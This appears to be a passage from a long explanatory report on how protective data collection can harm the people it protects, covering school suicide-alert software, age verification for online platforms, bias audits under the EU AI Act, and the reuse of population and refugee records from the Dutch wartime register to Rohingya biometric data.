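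Missed students are harder to count than false alarms, because a school can review its alerts but has no list of the students the software missed. In the example with the strict threshold, the 40 missed students are among the 9,841 whom the software did not flag. A confidential survey of 1,000 unflagged students would find only about four of the 40, and only if they answered honestly.

Monitoring may also miss more students over time. The Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A student who hides harmless questions will probably hide serious ones too.

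Even a perfect detector helps only if someone responds well to its alerts. Owasso's schools received close to 1,000 software alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment. That same year Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at the high school, died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, which the families had made to the school themselves.

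Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor. One counsellor could not fully replace Gaggle, because one person could not watch over 22,000 students. But Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote RAND's report, says more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors to act on them.

### Cameras in aged care

In a South Australian trial, false alarms became so frequent that they caused staff to miss a real emergency. From March 2021 to March 2022, SA Health, the state health department, tested AI cameras and microphones in two residential care facilities. The system was meant to alert staff to events such as falls, but it produced more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as real events, or about 33 a day. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that many of them showed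 staff crouching. The software had correctly detected a movement on its list but could not tell whether it was dangerous.

In the trial's final months, staff could not respond to the alerts, and at least one unanswered alert was for a real fall, according to an official answer in the Parliament of South Australia (2022). HR Career's *Aged care AI slammed* reports that a federal health spokesperson said residents, families and staff had broadly accepted the technology. The spokesperson also said the false alerts had put nobody in danger, which is hard to accept given the unanswered fall.

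The school example shows how more sensitive software can lead to fewer people getting help. Suppose staff have time to look into 200 flags. With the strict threshold, they can check all 159 flags and find 60 students at risk. With the loose threshold, the software flags more of the students at risk, but it produces 585 flags in total, and staff can check only about a third of them. If they choose at random, they will find about 31 students, so the system as a whole, including the staff who respond, is less sensitive.

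### Chatbots that raise the alarm

Chatbots are a natural place to look for distress because people confide in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* also covers the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI, which had no way to direct him to help when he showed signs of self-harm. The review recommends assessing whole conversations, since the danger may not show in any single message, and requiring services to refer serious cases to a person. Like the proposal by Xu and colleagues, this would require the company to monitor every user more closely.

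Companies have begun to build such alerts. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might report users to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat to other people. In September it introduced alerts for parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, sent if the system detects signs of acute distress. GoGuardian (2025) extended Beacon to students' conversations with AI the same month.

Alongside, a chatbot for schools, asks the student before it treats a warning sign as real. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, software screens everything students type for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. If it finds one, the chatbot tells the student that it is concerned about a risk of serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. A student who confirms a severe problem answers questions about how serious it is, gets a crisis line number and makes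 a safety plan, while the system emails and texts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours.

This second check helps reduce false alarms and gives the student the first chance to correct a mistake. The student also knows about the alert, unlike in Lawrence or Vancouver. The clinician's review is necessary because some students in danger will say they are fine, but it means that a person reads the chat even when the student has said there is no problem.

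The numbers are larger for a chatbot that anyone can use. If a service has 100 million users and 0.1% of them are in serious danger, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would find 90,000 people in danger and wrongly flag 999,000 others. About 8% of its alerts would be correct. A company could hire reviewers to remove most of the false alarms, but they would have to read about a million private conversations with people who were in no danger.

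Who receives an alert matters as much as how accurate it is. A parent can reach a teenager faster than a school can, but some teenagers are in distress because of a parent. The parental monitoring app MMGuardian scans messages on children's phones and notifies parents directly. It has identified more than 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk. Its algorithm is proprietary and no one has independently validated its alerts, according to *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, so parents cannot know how likely an alert is to be right.

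## Why protecting one group can mean sorting everyone

School monitoring software reads every student's messages because nobody knows in advance which students are in danger. Rules that protect a known group, such as children, have a related problem because somebody has to find out who belongs to the group, and that can mean checking many people who don't.

How many people have to be checked depends on whether the rule gives the group something or takes something away. A cinema that offers a student discount only needs to see student ID from people who ask for the discount. A website that bans under-16s can't expect them to say so, so everyone else has to prove they are older. If 5% of its users are under 16, it has to check 19 older people for every child.

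Offline age checks usually collect little data. A bartender asks a few young-looking customers for identification and hands it back. A website's operator cannot see visitors, so it needs data about them. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues observe that writing vulnerability into law encourages people to reduce it to criteria, thresholds and checklists. An age limit is one of the simplest thresholds, but enforcing it online now requires data about adults as well as children.

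### Ways to check an age

Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, examines 32 services. Their users completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The main methods differ in what data they collect and who holds it.

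| Method | What it collects | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matching | A passport or driving licence, and a live picture to compare with it | Usually an outside company |
| Facial age estimation | A picture or video of the face, but no name | An outside company, the platform or only the user's phone |
| Age inference (behavioural prediction) | Account details and a continuing record of what the user does | The platform |
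| Cryptographic proof | Proof of identity once, then only the answer "old enough" | The issuer knows the identity, and the website gets the answer |

Services told Ofcom that they keep little data from age checks. One pornography site's contractor holds face pictures and identity documents for up to an hour, while one social media service generally stores data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days. Two services analyse the face on the user's device, so the picture never reaches a server. Several pornography sites learn only whether the visitor passed the check.

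Age inference needs no document or selfie, and platforms that use it told Ofcom that this makes it less intrusive. They also said that demanding identity documents would mean collecting a lot of new data from young users. But the model has to keep analysing every user's behaviour. Ofcom left these estimates out of its total of 69 million because the models usually re-estimate each user's age so often that the estimates would have dominated the count. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to the protection paradox, because it protects children through more of the profiling that platforms already use to hold their attention.

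A cryptographic proof separates the question of age from the question of identity:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a bank, checks the person's age once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone.
2. A website asks whether the visitor is over 18.
3. The phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date, without revealing the date or the name.
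4. The website checks the proof and learns only that the answer is yes.

If the phone creates a new proof each time, two websites cannot compare proofs to find out that they have the same visitor. But everyone still has to obtain a credential, and a teenager can borrow an older sibling's phone. Convenience is also a problem. Digital identity services, which also verify a person once and reuse the result elsewhere, accounted for only 2% of completed checks on the pornography sites Ofcom studied. One provider dropped them after a week because users were giving up partway through.

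### How often a face gives the wrong answer

Facial age estimation made up 68% of completed checks on those sites. Its errors matter most near the age limit. Suppose that the software's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The chance that someone of true age *a* passes a cut-off *c* is then:

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((*c* − *a*) ÷ 3)

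Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For a 17-year-old and a cut-off of 18, that value is 1/3, and about 37% of the curve lies above it.

| True age | Pass with a cut-off at 18 | Pass with a cut-off at 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 2% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% |

The higher cut-off, which Ofcom calls a "challenge age", provides a safety margin. People who seem younger than 21 have to prove in another way that they are over 18. The margin cuts the share of 17-year-olds who get through from 37% to 9%, but raises the share of 20-year-olds who have to show more proof from 25% to 63%. Four of the five social media services that used face checks to control access to adult content had no such margin when Ofcom collected its data.

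Real software seems to be slightly less accurate than this example, where a standard deviation of 3 years means an average error of about 2.4 years. The best average errors in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test results from October 2024 were about 2.75 years, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. With errors of that size, about 12% of 17-year-olds would pass the cut-off at 21. In 2014 the best average error NIST found was 4.3 years, which would have let through about 23%.

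NIST also runs a test called Challenge 25, in which the software lets a person through only if it estimates their age at 25 or older. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported that in the first round, in 2024, the rate of wrong passes on application photos ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The bell curve in the example would give a rate of only 0.4% for 17-year-olds, so large errors are probably more common than the curve implies.

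A wider margin therefore keeps more children out, but it also sends more adults to a stronger check, often of an identity document. Those documents can then be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers had breached a customer service contractor and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about age, so the users at risk were people the system had misjudged or who feared it had.

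Deleting documents quickly would limit such a leak, and Ofcom's examples suggest that many services try to do this. Quick deletion is harder when a user appeals, because a person needs time to review the appeal. Ofcom wants more services to offer appeals, since many have none, but each appeal is another reason to store a passport photo.

### The British and Australian age limits

Regulators have serious reasons for accepting these drawbacks. More than half of children in Australia told researchers they had been cyberbullied, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Almost half of the 13- to 15-year-olds who had been cyberbullied said the latest incident happened on social media. The British government wants to keep children away from grooming, harmful content and endless feeds. The UK Safer Internet Centre told Ofcom that 24% of the cases its harmful content service received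 involved under-18s. It took this as a sign that such content persists where age checks are weak and moderation is minimal.

Since July 2025, British law has required pornography sites to use highly effective age checks, and social media services to use them if they allow the most harmful kinds of content. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), an announcement by the UK's digital and culture department, extends the checks to social media accounts. From 26 May 2027, the services it covers will have to keep under-16s off their platforms. The government expects these to include YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and Discord, despite Discord's leak.

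Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that Ofcom found four methods reliable for an age limit of 16: photo ID matching, bank records, digital identity services and facial age estimation, preferably backed by a second check. All four depend on photo ID at some stage. Credit cards are unsuitable because they prove only that someone is 18, so they cannot show that a 16- or 17-year-old is old enough. Many adults will also have to pass a check, although DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) describes how people with an old account, a linked credit card or a known email address can avoid one if the platform already has enough data about them.

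Early British results are mixed. Visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after age checks began, though the use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, may explain part of the fall. Ofcom found that some children still try to visit pornography sites and that checks often seem to deter them. But 47% of the pornography sites that 8- to 14-year-olds visited had no checks. Only 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though others may have done so without admitting it.

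The benefits of age checks are less clear on social media. In the spring of 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. That winter, after the checks began, 73% did. In a separate question, the share who had seen something inappropriate that upset them fell from 29% to 24%. A platform that has correctly identified a user as 13 can still recommend a harmful video to her, and some platforms fail to identify children in the first place. Ofcom estimated how many children used four services with age inference, and in some cases the services' own counts were consistently lower. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules out age inference for enforcing a ban because a child has to use the service for a while before the model can estimate their age.

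Australia has barred under-16s from having accounts on restricted platforms since 10 December 2025. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). The country has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or abandoned. A survey gives a better idea of the ban's effect. eSafety found that three months after the ban began, the share of under-16s with an account had dropped from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who used a restricted platform, with or without an account, had fallen only from about 86% to 81.5%.

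Around half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age, FBC News reports. Others said their accounts already listed them as 16 or older, or that the software had judged them too old for the ban. These results suggest that children kept their accounts more often because platforms did not check than because checks failed. In June 2026 the Australian government proposed doubling the maximum penalties and letting eSafety demand evidence of what platforms do, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*. Stricter enforcement would probably remove more children from the platforms, but it would also require checks on many more adults.

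### Europe's app and chatbots that guess

The European Union has placed more emphasis on cryptographic proofs. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that recommend age verification for pornography and gambling sites, and a prototype app designed to prove that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else. Five countries, including Denmark and France, agreed to test it. If the app works as intended, pornography sites would never hold users' passports, so a breach there could not expose them.

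Companies that run AI chatbots have tended to predict users' ages. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters and introduced age checks, including its own age-prediction model. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and what times of day it is used. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, which an adult can lift by submitting a selfie or an identity document.

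A chatbot has more evidence of a user's age than most websites do, because people tell it about things like homework or a divorce. This may make its guesses more accurate, but it also gives the company a reason to examine private conversations for a purpose the user never had in mind. An adult who wants to avoid both having their age guessed and showing a document to prove it has to accept a chatbot built for a 15-year-old.

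### Looking for discrimination

Software that estimates age can treat groups unequally. Biometric Update reports that the developer Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years only in its latest version. Suppose the average error were 3.5 years for one group and 2.4 for another, and the software sent anyone it estimated to be under 21 for a further check. It would send 18% of 25-year-olds in the first group and 9% in the second. Nobody could detect this difference without knowing which group each face belongs to.

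The same is true of software that sorts job applicants or borrowers. To show that it disadvantages people because of their race, health or sexuality, an auditor has to compare groups, which requires information that many people would rather not give to an employer or a bank. Auditors can get this information in several ways, or do without it.

The auditor can ask people about their religion or sexuality. They know these things better than any model can infer them, and they can refuse to answer. But those with the most to fear from disclosure are the most likely to refuse, so the audit may miss the people it is meant to protect.

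The auditor can also guess which group each person belongs to. In the United States, lenders and regulators often estimate a borrower's race from surname and neighbourhood. Because people aren't asked, they can't refuse to answer, and they can be given a label they would reject. Guessing also tends to understate discrimination. Suppose a bank approves 60% of majority applicants and 40% of applicants from a minority that makes up a tenth of the total. A model guesses each applicant's group correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions. Because the minority is small, only 31% of the people the model places in it belong there. The measured approval rates would be about 59% for the majority and 54% for the minority, so a gap of 20 points would look like one of less than 6. An auditor who knew the model's error rates could correct for this, but learning them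 means asking at least some people which group they belong to.

A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, can hold the answers instead. The company sends it decisions labeled with code numbers and gets back an approval rate for each group, without learning who belongs to which. The arrangement depends on the third party's security and on each group being large enough that its approval rate does not identify anyone in it.

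Collecting no sensitive data protects people from leaks but not from discrimination. A model trained without data on race can still infer it from postcodes, and a company without the data can truthfully say it has found no problem. Auditors can detect some discrimination by using invented people, for instance by submitting pairs of identical job applications under different names. This would catch software that penalises foreign-sounding names, but it would miss software that penalises gaps in employment, which may hit people with chronic illnesses hardest, unless the auditor already suspected the problem and included such gaps in the test applications.

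### What European law allows

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this was strictly necessary and other data would not work. Providers had to limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the rule. The EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about using sensitive data to detect bias in a joint opinion the following January, and negotiators later restored the "strict necessity" standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

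Its new Article 4a keeps the main conditions for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists them: synthetic or anonymised data would not achieve the aim, technical limits prevent re-use, security is state of the art, and the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias. The larger change is that providers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that use them, may now also rely on the rule.

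The extension makes sense, because a system can treat people unfairly without being legally classified as high-risk. It also means that many more companies may hold records of their users' health or ethnicity. The article permits companies to look for bias but does not require it, so a company that would rather not know can choose not to collect the data.

### Sampling people or checking them all

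On the test of necessity, an audit has an advantage that an age gate lacks. An audit measures how a system treats a group, so it can use a sample, as a count of children's screen time can. For the difference between two approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error, *E*, is:

*E* = 1.96 × √(0.25 × (1 ÷ *n*₁ + 1 ÷ *n*₂))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people sampled from each group. If the groups are equally large, about 1,540 people in total are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. An age gate, however, has to decide about each visitor. Checking 1,540 visitors would show roughly what share of all visitors were children, but it would not keep out the children who weren't checked.

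The advantage shrinks when the group is small. With a random sample, the auditor would need to question about 4,270 people if the group made up 10% of the population and about 38,800 if it made up 1%. Most of them would answer a question about, say, their gender identity only so that the auditor could find the few hundred who belonged to the group. Recruiting through a patients' association or a community organization would avoid questioning everyone else, although volunteers may not be typical of the group.

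Whether a bank has to ask everyone which group they belong to also depends on how it fixes the problems an audit finds. If developers retrain the model on better data, they can delete the sensitive records afterwards. If they set a different threshold for each group, the system needs the group of every person it judges, so the bank has to ask everyone.

An age gate can come closer to the audit by restricting less content, because fewer users then need to be checked. Five of the nine social media services in Ofcom's sample check only users who want to open adult content, and only a small share of their users had completed a check. This works well when the danger lies in particular videos or channels, but not when the government considers the feed itself harmful, as the British government now does. From May 2027 the age limit will apply to the account, so a 50-year-old who only wants to look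 at gardening pictures will have to prove their age unless the platform has already determined it.

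## How records made for protection are reused

A website can delete the data from an age check within minutes, but a refugee agency or a population office has to keep its records for years. In that time, someone may use them for a purpose nobody originally intended, which is known as function creep.

Reuse usually happens in stages. An agency collects names and addresses to run a service, along with a sensitive detail such as religion or place of origin. It keeps the file up to date so that it doesn't have to ask again. Then somebody else takes control of the file, or the agency takes on a new task. Whoever now uses the file can quickly pick out everyone in the sensitive category, although collecting the same information from scratch might have taken years and met resistance.

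Data protection laws generally try to prevent such reuse. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on humanitarian work (Marelli, 2024), explains that they require organisations to collect personal data for specific purposes and to get consent, or find another legal basis, before using it for incompatible ones. But governments can suspend such rules. *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a study of how states have used population data to commit human rights abuses (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), reports that the United States set aside the confidentiality of its census records in both world wars.

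Data collected to protect people can be reused for other purposes in four ways: a new regime takes over the office that holds the records, the holder shares them under an agreement, an attacker steals them, or someone copies the method and builds their own records.

### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 they kept a separate card for each resident. People had to report every change of address, and the cards noted which Jewish congregation, if any, a person belonged to. H. W. Methorst, head of the national statistics office, wrote proudly in 1938 that the system would follow everyone "from cradle to grave" and would help local government and social research. The system was meant for ordinary administration, not to protect any particular group.

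Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940. Seltzer and Anderson describe how J. L. Lentz, the head of the population registration office, quickly adapted its system to create special registers of Jews and Roma, which helped the occupiers find people and deport them to the death camps.

*Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) shows from the office's correspondence that the occupiers first wanted to extract a list of Jews from the existing cards. Lentz objected that the cards showed only membership of a congregation, and that tracing everyone's grandparents would take years. In January 1941 the occupiers instead ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did, and the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as "full" Jews.

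The old register still helped the occupiers. Many people complied partly because they assumed the authorities could look up the information anyway. Clerks then marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and a small clip to make them quick to find. By 1942 some addresses on the registration forms were out of date, so the occupiers demanded new lists from the municipalities, whose registers had the current addresses. Most Jews received a summons at those addresses or were taken from their homes.

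Even the total from the 1941 forms did harm. The forms recorded 18,886 "full" Jews with non-Jewish spouses. Officials thought this was too many and made these couples declare their marriages again. By late November 1942 only about 9,500 people had done so, and the occupiers exempted them from deportation. Tammes suggests that thousands more might have qualified for exemption if nobody had counted the marriages.

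### How much the register mattered

Seltzer and Anderson report that 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The Dutch register may not explain the whole gap. In *The Netherlands*, an article for the Anne Frank House, the historians Griffioen and Zeller use slightly different figures and describe several other differences between the countries.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
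|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share killed | about 74% | about 38% | about 25% |
| German police control of deportations | Almost complete | Partial | Shared with the French government |
| Share of deportees arrested by local police | One in four | One in six | Two in three |
| Networks for hiding people | Mostly after spring 1943 | Soon after deportations began in 1942 | Soon after deportations began in 1942 |

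Griffioen and Zeller put most weight on the German police's control, their use of deception to keep people from hiding, and the late start of the Dutch networks. All three countries also made Jews register. Belgian towns kept a separate card index of Jewish residents, and Antwerp hired forty extra staff to update its index, so the Dutch lists were probably not much better.

Tammes compared 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, and found no significant link between registration and the share of Jews killed. Where registration preceded the killing, the share ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, Greece. Of the four places with no registration, three lost at least 90% of their Jewish population. There the killers relied on local police and residents to point out their Jewish neighbours. Registration was not necessary for genocide. But the comparison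 mixes very different kinds of persecution, so it is weak evidence of how the occupiers would have managed without lists in the Netherlands.

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) compares survival rates within the country. About 25% of the Jews registered in Amsterdam survived, 46% in the city of Utrecht and 52% in Enschede, although every municipality registered people in the same way. Uniform registration cannot explain these differences, but it could still have lowered survival everywhere, so Croes goes too far in concluding that registration cannot explain the low national rate. Croes's milder claim, that registration could make persecution easier without guaranteeing its success, fits the evidence better.

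Researchers also disagree about whether refugees survived by avoiding registration. Seltzer and Anderson observe that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. Croes reports that hardly anyone is known to have refused to register, and that outside Amsterdam, German Jews survived no more often than Dutch Jews. However, his figures come from the registration lists, so they leave out any refugees who avoided registering.

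The lack of a register helped Denmark's Jews escape deportation. When the Germans decided to deport the country's 8,000 Jews in 1943, they had no list they could use to post a summons to every Jewish household. They raided the Jewish community's offices for names but found little, because its leaders had moved the files to public archives. Word of the plan leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat. The leak and the nearby neutral country also helped.

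The Dutch register therefore probably made the deportations faster and easier to organise. Nobody can say how many of the deaths it caused.

### Sharing data with the country refugees fled

A government can also use records against people without a change of regime. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to help with their internment. The bureau has denied handing over names, and Seltzer and Anderson know of no definitive evidence that it did. But a total for a single block can be enough to plan a round-up, so publishing only totals protects people less when each total covers a small area.

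The records in the Rohingya case named individuals. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority to whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship, and since 2016 more than 800,000 of them have fled to Bangladesh or been driven there. In June 2018 the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the Bangladeshi government jointly began to register them. They recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. In return, refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food, health care and other services.

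Bangladesh then sent some of this information to Myanmar so Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. By early 2021, Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, and Myanmar had agreed to take back about 42,000 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021).

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said staff had not asked permission to share their data with Myanmar. One of these refugees later noticed that someone had ticked "yes" for him on a receipt printed only in English, which few of the refugees can read. The one man who was asked said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card". In September 2018, a UNHCR official had said on a community radio show that the card was not connected to repatriation.

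UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had explained the purposes and asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and that refugees who refused could still get a card. It argued that most Rohingya lack papers proving where they come from, so the checks would protect their right to go home. It also said its monitoring had found no harm, though it conceded that some refugees might have needed a fuller explanation.

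The interviews cannot show how common the problem was, because the 24 people were far from a random sample. Of them, 21 were on the list of those Myanmar had cleared, compared with about 5% of all the names submitted. But UNHCR said only that the vast majority consented, not how many refused. A refusal rate near zero would itself suggest that people felt they had no choice.

Bangladesh had not forced any of these refugees to return by June 2021. The harm Human Rights Watch documented was fear. All 21 people on the cleared list had gone into hiding in other camps, and an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to force the first group onto buses in November 2018.

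Bangladesh had collected its own biometric data in 2017, and only the lists it submitted from 2019 onwards drew on the joint registration with UNHCR. But the joint registration added details about origin and family that the government's first registration lacked, and an evaluation for UNHCR had noted that Myanmar would require them.

The protection paradox fits this case unusually well. Myanmar had long used household lists and identity cards to control the Rohingya and deny them citizenship, and it then received a new list of them from a register made to protect them in exile.

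Rahman, in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data could help to force people back and would be almost impossible to get rid of once shared. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and inherited the lists. In April 2025 Bangladesh's government announced that Myanmar had confirmed 180,000 people on them as eligible to return and was still checking the photographs and names of another 70,000.

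### Why agencies collect fingerprints

Aid agencies give several reasons for biometric registration, and each requires a different amount of stored data.

The strongest argument for these records is that people without papers need some way to prove who they are. The Smart Card gave Rohingya refugees valid identification and carried a written commitment that nobody should force them to return. Human Rights Watch calls UNHCR's role in this vital, but doubts that the cards required so much biometric data. To check that a card belongs to the person holding it, a machine only has to compare a finger with a fingerprint stored on the card. The 2019 biometrics policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lets people who receive aid keep their biometric data on a card in this way instead of in a central database.

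Catching duplicate claims is harder. To find someone who has registered twice under different names, the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already on file, which requires a shared database. Among 830,000 people there are about 344 billion possible pairs:

830,000 × 829,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 344 billion

Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, it would produce about 344 false matches. Someone would have to review each match before cutting off anyone's food.

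Agencies also want to stop fraud. In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its food aid in Sana'a, Yemen, affecting about 850,000 people, after talks with the Houthi authorities stalled over controls to prevent food diversion, including biometric registration. Fingerprint checks can stop one person from collecting two rations, but they can't stop an official from diverting a truck before it reaches the distribution site. How much food these checks save depends on where it goes missing, and an agency should find that out before it builds a database.

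### The attack on the Red Cross

In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announced that attackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their relatives, detainees, and families separated by conflict, migration or disaster. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the data. The ICRC later said that the attackers had got in on 9 November 2021 through a flaw it had not patched, and that it had taken 70 days to notice. It said it had found no sign that anyone had published or traded the data.

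The ICRC faced a deliberate attack on its own servers, whereas the school district sent reporters unprotected links to students' writing. The ICRC's data were also clearly necessary, since nobody can reunite a family without names and locations. Separate databases would have limited what one break-in could expose, but a mother in one country and a son in another can find each other only if someone can search records from both countries.

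The ICRC had to take its systems offline, which disrupted the search for missing relatives. That harm is certain, but any further harm depends on who has the data. A list of detainees' families is of little use to an ordinary thief but very useful to the government those families fled, and they may never learn whether a thief or the government took it.

### Reusing the method

An agency's methods can be reused even if it deletes every record. Marelli mentions a trial in India in which face recognition software reportedly identified nearly 3,000 missing children within four days by comparing their photographs with those of children in homes and orphanages. The police could use the same kind of software to look for a protester. Marelli also warns that if social media posts are analyzed to keep a demonstration safe, authorities could use the analysis to identify who took part.

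A study by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023 preprint; revised version in Nature, 2025) suggests that this kind of overlap is common in computer vision. It covers more than 19,000 papers from one conference and more than 23,000 patents that cite such papers. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold over the four decades studied.

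For the preprint, the researchers also hand-annotated a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that cited those papers, they told 404 Media for *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. In the published version, 90% of the sampled papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, according to Nature Asia (2025). Many papers referred to people as "objects", so a reader might not realise that an "object tracker" can follow a person down the street.

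The 90% figure comes from a sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which is still a large majority. But extracting data about humans is much broader than surveillance in the everyday sense, and includes what a driverless car does when it brakes for a pedestrian. The fivefold rise also partly reflects the growth of the field, which accounts for about a third of all published AI research, according to one estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

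A citation shows that someone involved in a patent considered the paper relevant, but not that anyone built the invention, that the invention depended on the paper, or that it harmed anybody. Some surveillance systems are also secret, so patents don't reveal all of them. The study is good evidence that research on images of people regularly contributes to patents for watching people, but it can't be used to estimate how much less surveillance there would be if a particular paper had never been published.

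The team planning the study of Dutch family vlogs could delete all its footage and still add to the risk if it released a detector tuned to find children in home videos, because anyone could run it on other families' videos. A detector built from widely available parts would add little risk, since someone with bad intentions could build it too.

### What makes reuse more likely

A file of names and addresses is far more useful to a persecutor than a sample survey, which leaves most people out. Addresses go out of date, so a register updated every week is more dangerous than an old one in an archive. Age matters less for fingerprint records, because fingerprints hardly change.

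The choice of category matters as much. A person's religion or ethnicity stays useful to a persecutor for decades, whereas Togo's poverty scores lost accuracy within about 18 months and would interest few persecutors. In the 1930s, Belgian officials in Rwanda used a population register to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi. The register outlasted colonial rule, and the organisers of the 1994 genocide used it to plan the killing. The Dutch authorities learned from the occupation and removed religion from the census and the population register soon after the war. But the dangerous category is not always predictable. Seltzer and Anderson point out that some regimes have targeted city dwellers or people with an advanced education.

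When records are stored centrally, a single order, agreement or break-in can expose all of them. Spreading them across many offices helps only if some offices would refuse to hand them over. Dutch registers were local, but Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the registration of Jews.

Destroying records in time can help, though a determined persecutor may compile new ones. When Italian forces withdrew from Athens in 1943, they destroyed their lists of the city's Jews. The Germans demanded a new list from the Jewish community, but Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the community's leaders refused. A German general then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and deportations from Athens began in March 1944.

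## Who decides for the people being protected

In 1943 the leaders of Athens's Jewish community were able to refuse a demand for a list of names. People in a protective database rarely get that choice. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues treat this as part of the paradox, because people with technical and institutional power claim the authority to act for others. This objection would apply even if a project collected very little data, stored it safely and deleted it on time.

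### The price of protection

In a 2003 essay, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young described a bargain in the traditional image of the family. The husband and father guards the household against dangerous outsiders, and in return his wife and children obey him. He need not be cruel, and his authority looks like kindness because he takes risks out of love for them. Young thought the US government offered its citizens a similar bargain after the attacks of September 11, 2001, promising them safety and expecting them to accept fewer civil liberties. She also warned feminists against becoming the protectors of women in poorer countries.

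The political theorist Wendy Brown (1995) made a related argument about law in *States of Injury*. Campaigners who ask the state to ban pornography or hate speech want to help the victims, but Brown thinks they also strengthen the state and portray victims as so helpless that they will always need its protection. Brown writes that "the heavy price of institutionalized protection is always a measure of dependence" and that the protected also have to follow the protector's rules. Brown would rather give them a share of power.

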